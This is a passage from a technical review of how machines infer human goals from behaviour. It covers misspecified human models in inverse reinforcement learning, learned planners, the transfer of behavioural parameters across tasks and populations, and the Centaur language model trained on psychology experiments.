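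For example, a person can have chocolate today, which they value at 1, or cake tomorrow, which they value at 1.5. Their discount factor is 0.5, so the cake counts for 0.75, and with β = 1 they choose the chocolate 56% of the time. An observer who knows the value of the chocolate but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the cake is worth only 0.83. When both are available at once, a machine that relies on this estimate will bring the chocolate, although the person would rather have the cake.

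Both tests demand an exact match, and Skalse and Abate suspected that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies. A year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no tests with a threshold on the size of the error. It concluded that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this need not matter to someone who only wants to copy the demonstrator, because an inferred reward function can help with copying even if it doesn't match what the demonstrator intended.

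### When a small error stays small

The most hopeful result is in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). In their setup, the reward function depends on one or more unknown numbers, θ, and the observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the model is exactly right.

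When the environment has a continuous range of actions, even a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred θ. For any set of demonstrations, any assumed model and any limit on divergence from that model, however small, there is a possible demonstrator who stays within the limit in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, but whose θ the observer misjudges. The squared error in the observer's estimate is more than half the largest possible.

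For example, suppose a dial runs from 0 to 1, and people with θ near 1 want a high setting while people with θ near 0 want a low one. Suppose also that people who want a low setting vastly overvalue a narrow strip of the dial at 1. If the strip is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the assumed model, which leaves it out, is almost exactly right. But if the only recorded action is a setting of 1, the observer infers that the person wants a high setting. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect the same actions that the observer happened to record.

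They then prove that the error stays under control if the true and assumed policies are both strongly log-concave in θ. This means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. Under this condition,

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* is the true value, θ̃ the inferred one, π* the person's policy, π̃ the assumed policy, and D the divergence between the two policies at θ*. The left side is the expected squared error over possible sets of demonstrations. The proof relies on the curvature, which makes any θ far from the best-fitting one fit much worse. A slightly wrong model changes the fit only slightly, so it cannot move the best-fitting θ very far.

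The average divergence on the right-hand side of the bound is taken over the states that the demonstrators visited, weighted by how often they visited them. If nobody in the recordings got lost, the bound would be small even if the model were very wrong about how people behave when they are lost, and the goal inferred from those recordings would be sound. But if the observer applied the same model to recordings from an unfamiliar city, where people often get lost, the bound calculated from the first recordings would no longer apply.

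The bound also covers only the error in θ, not the harm a machine might do by acting on the inferred θ. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small disagreement about rewards leads to a large difference in results, so they offer no guarantee about performance in a new environment.

Log-concavity is a natural condition, but it can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the curve has two peaks. The guarantee also depends on the constant c, and it is weakest for people who rarely err. For a choice between two actions under noisy rationality with β = 1, where θ is the difference in value between them, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen action. If θ can be as large as 3, p reaches 95%, c falls to 0.045 and the factor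 2/c rises to 44.

Two further bounds link the divergence to specific biases, one to a false belief about what actions cause and the other to a wrong discount factor. In both, the divergence shrinks to zero along with the bias, but the multipliers are very large. With the five actions, discount factor of 0.98 and top reward of 3 used in Hong and colleagues' grid tests, the multiplier for a false belief is 75,000. Only experiments can show how large the error is in practice.

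In the grid tests, a simulated person could take a dangerous route past lava to a goal worth θ, or settle for a nearer square worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. Hong and colleagues increased each bias step by step in three grids, and in all three the error in the inferred θ grew gradually with the divergence. This differs from Skalse and Abate's results mainly because the observer here had only one number to find. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify θ, which rules out the ambiguity that makes a wrong discount factor so damaging.

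The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown θ was the pad's horizontal position. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate all ten players, then gave the observer models that mixed this program with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the imitation program's share increased.

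This is encouraging, but the imitation program also served as the true human policy, so each model in the series was a step along a straight line towards that policy. Real improvements to a model of human error may fix one bias and leave another unchanged. The test also pooled the players, which hid any differences between them, and used only one game with three pad positions.

### Learning the planner from many tasks

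An observer can try to learn the demonstrator's planner instead of assuming a particular one. Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours, as a good planner would, but training can adjust the weights so that it reproduces biased planning. To infer the reward function, a program can then keep the planner fixed and adjust a guessed reward function until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did.

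Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in similar ways in similar environments, so many tasks can reveal one shared planner. This assumption does not rule out the sign reversal described by Armstrong and Mindermann, so Shah and colleagues add one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, freezes it and uses it to infer the reward functions in the rest. The second algorithm assumes only that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, uses it to make an initial guess at the reward functions, and then adjusts the planner and the reward functions together to fit the real demonstrations.

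The tests used 8,000 simulated demonstrations on random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Each demonstration gave the complete policy for one grid. The first algorithm received the reward functions for 7,000 of the grids and had to infer the other 1,000. Of the 12 kinds of demonstrator, six always chose what seemed best to them: an optimal agent, two that discounted the future too steeply at short range, one that saw only nearby rewards, and two that under- or overestimated the risk of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the possible true reward the resulting policy earned.

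| Method | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, optimality assumed | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, noisy rationality assumed | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network learned, some goals known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network learned, near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, optimality assumed | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

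Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but most of the gain came from handling noise. For the noise-free demonstrators, four with a strong systematic bias and one who was short-sighted, the learned planners did no better than assuming optimality. An observer who knew only whether to expect noise, and picked the fixed assumption accordingly, would have averaged 85.7%, almost as much as the second algorithm. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy demonstrators who discounted the future too steeply, for whom knowing some of the goals raised the score from about 76% to about 99%.

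The network itself was the larger problem. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, against 86.9% for the first algorithm. The exact planner also recovered more than 96% for most of the biased but noise-free demonstrators, even though it wrongly assumed that they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that the task tolerates this mistake because anyone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even by a strange route. They conclude that for the foreseeable future the best approach is a compromise between learning biases from data and building in known ones.

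### Accurate predictions with the wrong goal

A result in the appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper matters more for this subject than the averages do. They tested how well each combination of planner and inferred reward function predicted the demonstrator's actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. They included a version of the second algorithm that learned the planner and the reward functions together, without the near-optimal starting point. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator.

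| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of possible reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Network learned from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network learned, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network learned, some goals known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network, optimality assumed | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Exact planner, optimality assumed | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted the demonstrator's moves most accurately recovered only 2.6% of the reward, while the least accurate method recovered the goal almost perfectly. The same two methods came first and last for all six noise-free demonstrators. Some of the spread may come from ties, since many squares offer several equally good moves and a program can pick a different one from the demonstrator without being wrong. But ties cannot explain why the most accurate predictor recovered so little of the reward.

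A likely explanation is that nothing tied the learned reward functions to their ordinary meaning. When a program trains a planner and a reward function together from scratch, it can store the demonstrator's goal in any form that this planner can use. The pair then predicts well, even on altered grids. But a different planner that treats the numbers as ordinary rewards, as a helpful machine would, heads for the wrong squares.

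This is a measured example of the problem that Steinhardt and Evans illustrated with the person who works for 99 days towards a goal on day 100. It also shows the limits of testing on held-out data. The altered grids were new environments, but a researcher who compared the methods only by their predictions on these grids would have chosen the one method that failed to find the goal. Good predictions in new environments are valuable evidence about a model of behaviour, but they do not guarantee that the model has inferred the right goal.

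### Going straight from behaviour to goals

If the learned planner is the weak point, one solution is to leave it out. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer reward functions directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward function is already known. These known rewards supply the outside assumption that the impossibility result requires. On Shah and colleagues' grids, with 5,000 training examples and 2,000 more for validation, the method came close to the maximum for all 12 kinds of demonstrator.

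It also works when the behaviour is not an attempt at the task. In a simulated robotics test, an arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured towards the goal without touching the object. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means the object is at the goal throughout, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82. Robots trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored zero or below.

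In the same paper's hardest demonstrations, the arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues compared breadth with depth by varying the number of tasks, which differed in where the goal was, and the number of situations in each task for which they gave the network the true reward.

| Tasks | Labelled situations per task | Total labels | Score for reaching | Score for picking and placing |
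|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 320,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 128,000 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

In both tests, 320,000 labels spread over 320 tasks worked better than 800,000 labels on 80 tasks. Spreading the labels even more thinly did not help, and it probably hurt performance on picking and placing. The comparison is imperfect because each extra task also added ten demonstrations. The tasks were also very similar, with the same arm and table but different targets.

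Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it observes, provided that this behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. This condition can easily fail. A network trained on arms that circle the side of the table opposite the goal will infer that the goal is on the far side from the movement, so it will send the robot the wrong way when a person simply points at what they want. A sufficiently flexible method can learn almost any relation between goals and behaviour, but its training gives it no basis for predicting a different relation in new people.

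The labels must also cover the situations the robot will later explore. Where they did not, the network sometimes inferred high rewards where there should have been none, and the robot learned to seek them out. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried predicting the right actions directly, which avoided much of this problem and worked better when there were few tasks. But those predictions, like any copied policy, can become wrong when the environment's dynamics change.

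Such labels are harder to collect from people than from a simulator, because somebody has to know what each person was trying to do. Schwarzer and colleagues used scripted robot arms, and Chan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues used simulated agents. Only Ghosal and colleagues, with seven participants, and Hong and colleagues, with ten players, studied real people, and they knew the goal because they had set it. Each group also worked on a single kind of task, so nobody could check whether the players who misjudged gravity in Lunar Lander would make a similar mistake when parking a car.

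## Whether findings from one task or data set carry over to another

Psychologists and economists have tested whether findings carry over from one task to another, using simpler problems than landing a spacecraft or parking a car, such as learning which button gives a reward or choosing between two gambles. Their results matter for goal inference because developers want to measure human error once and reuse the measurement elsewhere.

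### The same people in three learning games

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 play three learning games in one session. In the butterfly game, players saw one of four butterflies and guessed which of two flowers it preferred. In the box game, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, and the winning box switched sides without warning. In the button game, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, with two to five pictures to remember at a time. Players sought rewards in all three games, so the games differ more in their environments than in what players wanted.

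The researchers summarised each player's behaviour in a few numbers. One of them is the learning rate α, which sets how far a single outcome moves the player's estimate of what an option is worth:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

Eckstein and colleagues found that the same people's learning rates averaged 0.07 in one of the three games, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. If a player values a box at 0.5, opens it and finds a coin worth 1, these rates raise the estimate to 0.54, 0.61 and 0.89 respectively. The researchers also estimated decision noise, which for the butterfly and box games is 1/β in the formula for noisy rationality.

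| | Butterflies | Boxes | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the right answer change? | No | Yes, without warning | No |
| Chance of a reward for a right choice | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| Chance of a reward for a wrong choice | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Decision noise (1/β) | 0.095 | 0.33 | on another scale |

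The numbers differed more between games than between players of the same game. Much of this difference looks like sensible adjustment to each game. In the box game, old experience goes out of date, and fast learners notice a switch sooner. In the butterfly game, a wrong choice is rewarded 30% of the time, so fast learners would often trust a lucky guess.

Some of the difference comes from the models rather than the players. The best-fitting model of the button game has a separate component for working memory, which can account for the fast part of learning, leaving a low learning rate for the rest. The butterfly model has no such component, so its learning rate has to describe both parts. Consistent with this, Eckstein and colleagues found that players' learning rates with butterflies were related to their working-memory scores with buttons.

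Even if everyone speeds up in the box game, the fastest learners in one game might still be the fastest in another. To test this, the researchers used each player's standing in one game to predict their standing in another, adjusting for age. In the table below, a coefficient of 0 means that standing in one game does not help predict standing in the other. A coefficient of 0.28 means that a player one standard deviation above average in one game is expected to be 0.28 standard deviations above average in the other.

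| | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and buttons | Boxes and buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | not compared | not compared | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | not compared | 0.10 | not compared |

Only the four coefficients that involve the butterfly game, for noise and for learning from rewards, are reliably different from zero. The butterfly game has more in common with each of the other games than they have with each other, so similarity between games seems to matter. But even the largest coefficient explains less than a tenth of the variation between players.

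Weak links could mean that the estimates were poor. To check this, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players with the same parameters in all three games and analysed them in the same way. They found every link in the simulated players, and most of the human correlations were clearly weaker. The exceptions were learning from rewards between butterflies and boxes, and decision noise between butterflies and buttons. These two human correlations were not reliably below the simulated ones, so the small coefficients may understate how stable these characteristics are.

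The results for learning from failure were the hardest to reconcile. In the box game, the learning rate after no reward fell through childhood, reached its lowest point at around 13 to 15 and then rose. In the button game, it rose steadily into early adulthood. Two laboratories testing the same children, each with a different one of these games, would have published opposite accounts of adolescence. The likely reason is that an unrewarded button is always the wrong one, while the right box is empty a quarter of the time, so good players should react strongly to failure in the button game and mostly ignore it in the box game.

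How well and how attentively people played carried over best between games. This general trait accounted for 25% of the variation across all the researchers' measurements, more than any other difference between players. In every game, people who made noisier choices tended to play worse. This suggests that a record from one game can show something about how careful a person is, but much less about the particular way they learn.

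Eckstein and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate". A person could still have a stable planner, because they could follow a single rule for adjusting their learning rate to the environment and show a different rate in each game. Methods for learning a shared planner need this kind of stability. But a rate measured in one game is not enough to identify the rule, and three games are too few because they differ in the randomness of rewards, the switching and the load on memory all at once.

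### Similar gambles online and in the laboratory

Researchers who study choices under risk usually ask people to pick one of two gambles, each described by its possible payoffs and their probabilities. Until 2021, the largest collection of these problems contained fewer than 300. That year, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues presented choices13k in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. It has over 13,000 problems and the choices of 14,711 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker faced 20 problems and chose ten times in each. The main analysis used only the 9,831 problems that had known probabilities and included feedback.

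With this much data, Peterson and colleagues could let neural networks search whole families of theories. In expected utility theory, a gamble is worth

V = Σ u(x) p

where p is the probability of each payoff x and the curve u describes how much people value different amounts of money. Prospect theory replaces p with a second curve, because people may treat a probability as larger or smaller than it is. The networks found the best curves for each theory, and the researchers then removed the restriction that people value each gamble separately.

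| What the model allows | Problems in which it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Subjective value of money (expected utility) | 81.4% |
| Subjective probabilities as well (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| Any influence of one gamble on how people see the other | 84.8% |
| A mixture of two value curves and two probability curves | 84.2% |

Predictions improved most when a model's evaluation of one gamble could depend on the other gamble. The mixture in the last row, which Peterson and colleagues designed to be easier to understand, selects and blends its curves according to the problem. It predicts choices in new problems about as well as the unrestricted network and learns from less data. One of its value curves gives extra weight to losses, and one of its probability curves exaggerates small chances, as the classic theories say people do. On this account, the classic theories describe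 real habits of thought, but people use those habits only in some problems.

Small data sets also gave a misleading ranking of two versions of prospect theory. When Peterson and colleagues trained both on as few problems as earlier experiments had used, cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version, beat the original. With more problems, the original did better. When they fitted a single curve to all problems, it exaggerated small probabilities much less than in most earlier work, which they attribute partly to their wider range of problems. A researcher who had measured this bias on a few dozen classic problems would have overestimated it on others.

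Peterson and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their main analyses with 1,000 new problems and new participants, but they had recruited these participants online too. In 2024, other researchers used an older data set, CPC15, as a comparison to see whether the results would hold in a laboratory. It contains 150 problems and the choices of 446 people at two Israeli universities. Each person made 750 choices and earned 45 shekels on average, while the online workers had earned 75 cents plus a bonus.

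The group ran a transfer test, in which a model learns from one data set and predicts the other. If both record the same behaviour, the model should do nearly as well on the second as on unseen problems from the first. A network fitted to the laboratory choices had a squared error (multiplied by 100) of 0.53 on unseen laboratory problems and 2.77 on unseen online ones. Its predictions of the percentage of people who would choose a given gamble were typically off by about 7 percentage points in the laboratory and 17 online. Every model the group tried, from simple to complex, did much better on the kind of data it had learned from.

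Because 150 problems are too few to train the laboratory network, the group first trained it on choices simulated by a psychological model and then adjusted it to real ones. The simulated choices could explain some of its failure online. However, networks trained only on choices13k, without any simulated choices, predicted unseen online problems well but did worse on the laboratory data than a random forest, a simpler method, trained on the same online choices.

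The two data sets share few problems, so the group could not compare people's answers directly. It gave the same gambles to a network trained on laboratory data and one trained on online data, and looked at where their predictions differed. The payoffs and probabilities taken one at a time explained almost none of the disagreement, which depended on how clearly one gamble was better than the other. When one was much better, the online network predicted that choices would be split more evenly between the two than the laboratory network did.

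The pattern is clearest when one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of winning at least any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. For example, a coin toss for $10 or $5 dominates a coin toss for $8 or $5. In nearly all such problems, 84% to 100% of people in the laboratory chose the dominating gamble. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

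Problems in which one gamble dominates the other are especially useful for telling goals apart from mistakes. A cautious person and a reckless one should both take the dominating gamble, so a researcher can recognise the other choice as an error without knowing how the person feels about risk. The researcher only has to assume that people prefer more money to less. Most gambles don't allow this check, because a low-risk choice could come from either caution or a misunderstanding.

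The group then tried to turn laboratory predictions into online ones by adding decision noise. In their model, some online workers guess at random, and the others choose as laboratory participants do but less reliably:

P(online) = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × σ(0.62 × log-odds in the laboratory)

The log-odds of a probability P are log(P / (1 − P)), and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. About 28% of workers guess. For everyone else, the formula multiplies the log-odds by 0.62, which pulls the prediction towards an even split. If 95% of people in the laboratory would choose a gamble, the formula predicts that 76% would choose it online, and if 60% would choose it in the laboratory, it predicts 55% online. Under noisy rationality, the log-odds of a choice between two options equal β times the difference in value, so multiplying them by 0.62 is the same as cutting β by 38%.

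Adjusting only these two numbers to fit the online data cut the laboratory network's error on the online training problems from 2.69 to 1.49, closing more than half the gap between it and a network trained on choices13k. The same adjustment made its predictions for the laboratory data worse, as expected if the noise belongs to the online data. An observer who estimated β in the laboratory and used that value online would set β too high, which Ghosal and colleagues found to be more harmful than setting it too low.

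The formula describes the difference without explaining it. The online participants were American workers, and the laboratory participants were at Israeli universities. The two groups also differed in pay, surroundings and number of attempts at each problem, any of which could have changed how carefully they chose. Both data sets record only the share of people who chose each gamble. If 70% choose A, everyone may lean towards A, or 70% may be certain of A and 30% certain of B. The "noise" could therefore include real differences in taste, although this is unlikely in problems where one gamble dominates the other.

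The formula also affects Peterson and colleagues' discoveries. Prospect theory fell furthest behind their best network on two kinds of problem. One was dominated gambles, where the online workers also differed most from people in the laboratory. For these gambles, their mixture model replaces its usual calculation with a fixed probability learned from the online data. Guessing may also account for some of the apparent influence of one gamble on the other, because a model that only compares two separate values cannot represent people who looked at neither. But the gains in accuracy were not confined to dominated gambles, and nobody has shown that noise alone could produce them. The safest reading is that choices13k gives a much better picture of how choices vary from problem to problem, but that its error rate is specific to its setting.

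### New subject pools and new lotteries

One pair of data sets cannot show whether a loss of accuracy is typical or just bad luck. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) collected 44 subject pools (groups of participants) from 14 papers in experimental economics. Thirty of the pools came from a single study of 30 countries. Participants had stated their certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes, meaning the sure amount they considered just as good as playing each lottery. Each pool contained between 72 and 8,906 answers.

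To measure transfer error, Andrews and colleagues fit a model to one pool and calculate its average error in another. The raw figure is hard to interpret, because people who disagree widely with each other are hard for any model to predict. They therefore divide it by the lowest error that any of the models reaches when fitted to the new pool itself:

normalised transfer error = error of the transferred model / lowest error of any model fitted to the new pool

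The transfer shortfall, a term used in the latest version of the paper, is the transferred model's error divided by the best local model's error. If the transferred model misses by $6 and the best local model by $4, the shortfall is 1.5. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost by using data from elsewhere. A related ratio, transfer deterioration, compares the transferred model only with the same model refitted to the new pool, so it measures how much new data would help that model.

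The researchers compared two economic theories with two general-purpose learning methods. The theories were expected utility, with one adjustable number, and cumulative prospect theory, with up to four. In the simplest version of the latter, people replace a probability p with

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With γ = 0.6, they treat a 10% chance like a 21% chance and a 90% chance like a 79% chance. The general-purpose methods were kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries in its training data, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the top prize exceeds $20, and gives one prediction for each group.

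When the researchers trained and tested the methods on different answers from the same pool, both general-purpose methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. The margin was small, with average errors 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility. Someone who ran only this test would choose the random forest.

Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs. An earlier version of *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the normalised transfer error, which is the ratio of a method's error to the best achievable error. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. In a direct comparison, the random forest was sometimes far worse than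 prospect theory but rarely far better.

These ranges also work as forecasts for a pool that nobody has studied yet. If that pool comes from the same source as the 44, so that nothing marks it out in advance, the probability that the error falls within the range is at least

0.9 × (44 − 1) / (44 + 1) = 86%

The 0.9 is the share of observed errors that fall between the two percentiles, and the fraction adjusts for the new pool not being in the data. The 2023 version proved only 81% for the same range.

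The condition is hard to meet, because economists do not choose where to run experiments at random and most of these pools come from a single study. Andrews and colleagues therefore treated each of the 14 papers as one source, and the general-purpose methods still transferred worse. They also weighted the pools unequally, to imitate a future pool that differs systematically from the old ones. For any limit on how unequal the weights could be, prospect theory's worst case was no worse than the random forest's.

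The random forest does not seem to have failed mainly because flexible methods learn quirks of one group that do not hold in the next. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation using only the study of 30 countries, where participants had priced almost exactly the same 28 lotteries. This time the raw transfer errors of all the methods were indistinguishable, and the upper end of the normalised range stayed below 1.3 for every method. The random forest was as flexible as before and still had to transfer from one country to another, so it should have failed again if group quirks were the main problem.

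Next they split the same study's data by lottery. They pooled answers across countries for the 24 lotteries that participants in every country had priced, then trained each method on one lottery and tested its predictions on another. The economic theories did better by an even wider margin than in the original comparison. The advantage remained when each method learned from three or five lotteries.

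In an example from the paper, people value a coin toss for $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can match this value if it assumes people dislike risk to a certain degree, and a decision tree can match it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If people in another country value the same coin toss at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Suppose the lottery instead pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility with the same assumption about risk predicts just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery never pays less than $10.

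The theory helps because it specifies how a person's answers relate to one another, which the tree could learn only from many different lotteries. Having few adjustable numbers matters less than it seems to, since the four-number version of prospect theory can itself fit a wide range of patterns. A good theory can make up for some of the variety that a data set lacks, and more varied data can partly make up for the lack of a theory. In the comparison of all 44 pools, the gap between the theories and the general-purpose methods narrowed when the researchers trained on three pools instead of one.

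More data from a single pool would not remove a method's error elsewhere, because even with unlimited answers the method would find the rule that best fits that pool. Tuning on the same pool can even make transfer worse. When Andrews and colleagues followed standard practice and chose the settings of the general-purpose methods by testing on held-out answers from the training pool, the methods transferred less well than with their default settings.

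The results from the 30 countries do not show that people everywhere price lotteries alike. The normalised error compares a model with the best local one, which itself makes large errors because people within a country disagree. Suppose answers in one country typically differ by $5 from that country's average, and another country's average is $2 higher. A model that predicts the other country's average has an error of √(5² + 2²), or $5.39, which is only 8% more than the $5 error from predicting the local average. Such a small increase could easily be overlooked, even if the difference between the countries would matter to anyone setting prices there.

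### Task, setting or population

The comparisons differ in what they hold constant, which limits what each can explain.

| Comparison | People | Problems | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three learning games | Same | Different | Same session |
| choices13k and CPC15 | Different | Different, of a similar kind | Different |
| 44 subject pools | Different | Often different | Often different |
| 30 countries, shared lotteries | Different | Almost the same | One study, many places |
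| 24 lotteries, answers pooled | Same countries | Different | Same study |

The same people played all three learning games, so a difference between the games can't come from comparing different people, but it can come from the rules or from the model fitted to each game. Fitting the same model to all three would rule out the choice of model as the cause, but that model would describe at least one game badly. Almost everything differed between choices13k and CPC15, so attributing the result to online work, nationality or low pay would be a guess.

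The last two rows offer the clearest comparison because they divide the same study in two ways. Changing the country while keeping the same lotteries made little difference to which method did best, but changing the lotteries made a large difference. New problems were therefore a harder test for these methods than new populations, and answers from 30 countries to the same 28 questions would not have revealed the random forest's weakness. But every question in that study asked for the price of a lottery with two prizes. The learning games differ from each other far more than any two of those lotteries do, and economists have no equation like expected utility for predicting behaviour in the box game from behaviour in the butterfly game.

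## Language models trained on hundreds of behavioural experiments

If the box game and the butterfly game are both described in words, a language model can treat them as the same problem, predicting the next word. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* to train a single model, Centaur, on 160 psychological experiments. Centaur and its successors have learned from a much wider range of human tasks than any model discussed so far, so they are a good place to look for the effects of training on varied tasks.

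### How Centaur was made

Binz and colleagues chose experiments that had public records of every choice, that they could put into words without losing much, and that together covered many kinds of behaviour. They transcribed each participant's session in the second person, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In some experiments, including choices13k, people chose between gambles. In others they memorised digits, sorted shapes into categories, or learned which of several slot machines paid best.

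Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Meta had trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on data from behavioural experiments. They kept the original parameters fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones. Training adjusted the new parameters so that the model gave a higher probability to the key each participant pressed, and ignored how well the model predicted any other word. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

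The score for each prediction is

score = −ln P(the choice the person made)

and its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Lower is better. A model that was certain of the right answer scores 0, and one that guesses evenly between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. A difference between two scores corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. If one model scores 0.1 nats lower than another, it typically gave the real choices about 11% more probability.

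### Tests on new people, altered tasks and new subjects

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment, and also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
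| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

When tested on new people, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison favours Centaur somewhat, because each specialised model used the same parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to each person using their earlier choices.

The other three tests are progressively further from the training data. In the second row, players flew on magic carpets instead of spaceships, but the game was otherwise the same. The third row changes the environment only modestly, since Psych-101 already had games with two slot machines and games with more than three. The specialised model did badly there because its parameters came from a game with two machines. The last row is a new kind of task, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left logical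 reasoning out of the training data. Centaur gave people's actual answers about 31% more probability than Llama did. It also did well in six further types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

Centaur can also play the games itself when it is given its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one slot-machine game it averaged 54.1 points, while people averaged 52.8. In the spaceship game, some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated whatever choice had just been rewarded and some mixed the two, much as real players do. A model that had learned only how the average player behaves would not have shown this variety.

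The test furthest from Centaur's training data comes from software engineering. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) went through a review of 95 articles and found nine studies with usable data. Programmers in these studies did tasks such as working out what a piece of code would print or rating how readable it was. Centaur's predictions were closer to the programmers' answers than Llama's were, although nothing in Psych-101 resembles reading code.

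### The dispute over shortcuts

People tend to repeat their choices, so a model could predict many of them without using the task at all. In 2025, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu cut the transcripts of a few experiments down to little more than the participants' past choices and reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy. In one experiment, people had to estimate a number from several clues, and the shortened transcript left out the clues. Wei Liu and Nai Ding found the same year that removing the instructions made little difference. If these results held generally, Centaur would have learned that people repeat themselves, rather than how they handle each of the 160 experiments.

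Each critique covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger test in August 2026. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101, then gave eight of them transcripts from 27 experiments with more and more of the text removed. They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − score with full text)

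Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the score for giving each option equal probability. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance.

| What the model could read | R | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 | 12.5% |
| The same layout, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and were told | −0.12 | 75.7% |
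| Past choices and a list of the available keys | −0.26 | 11.7% |

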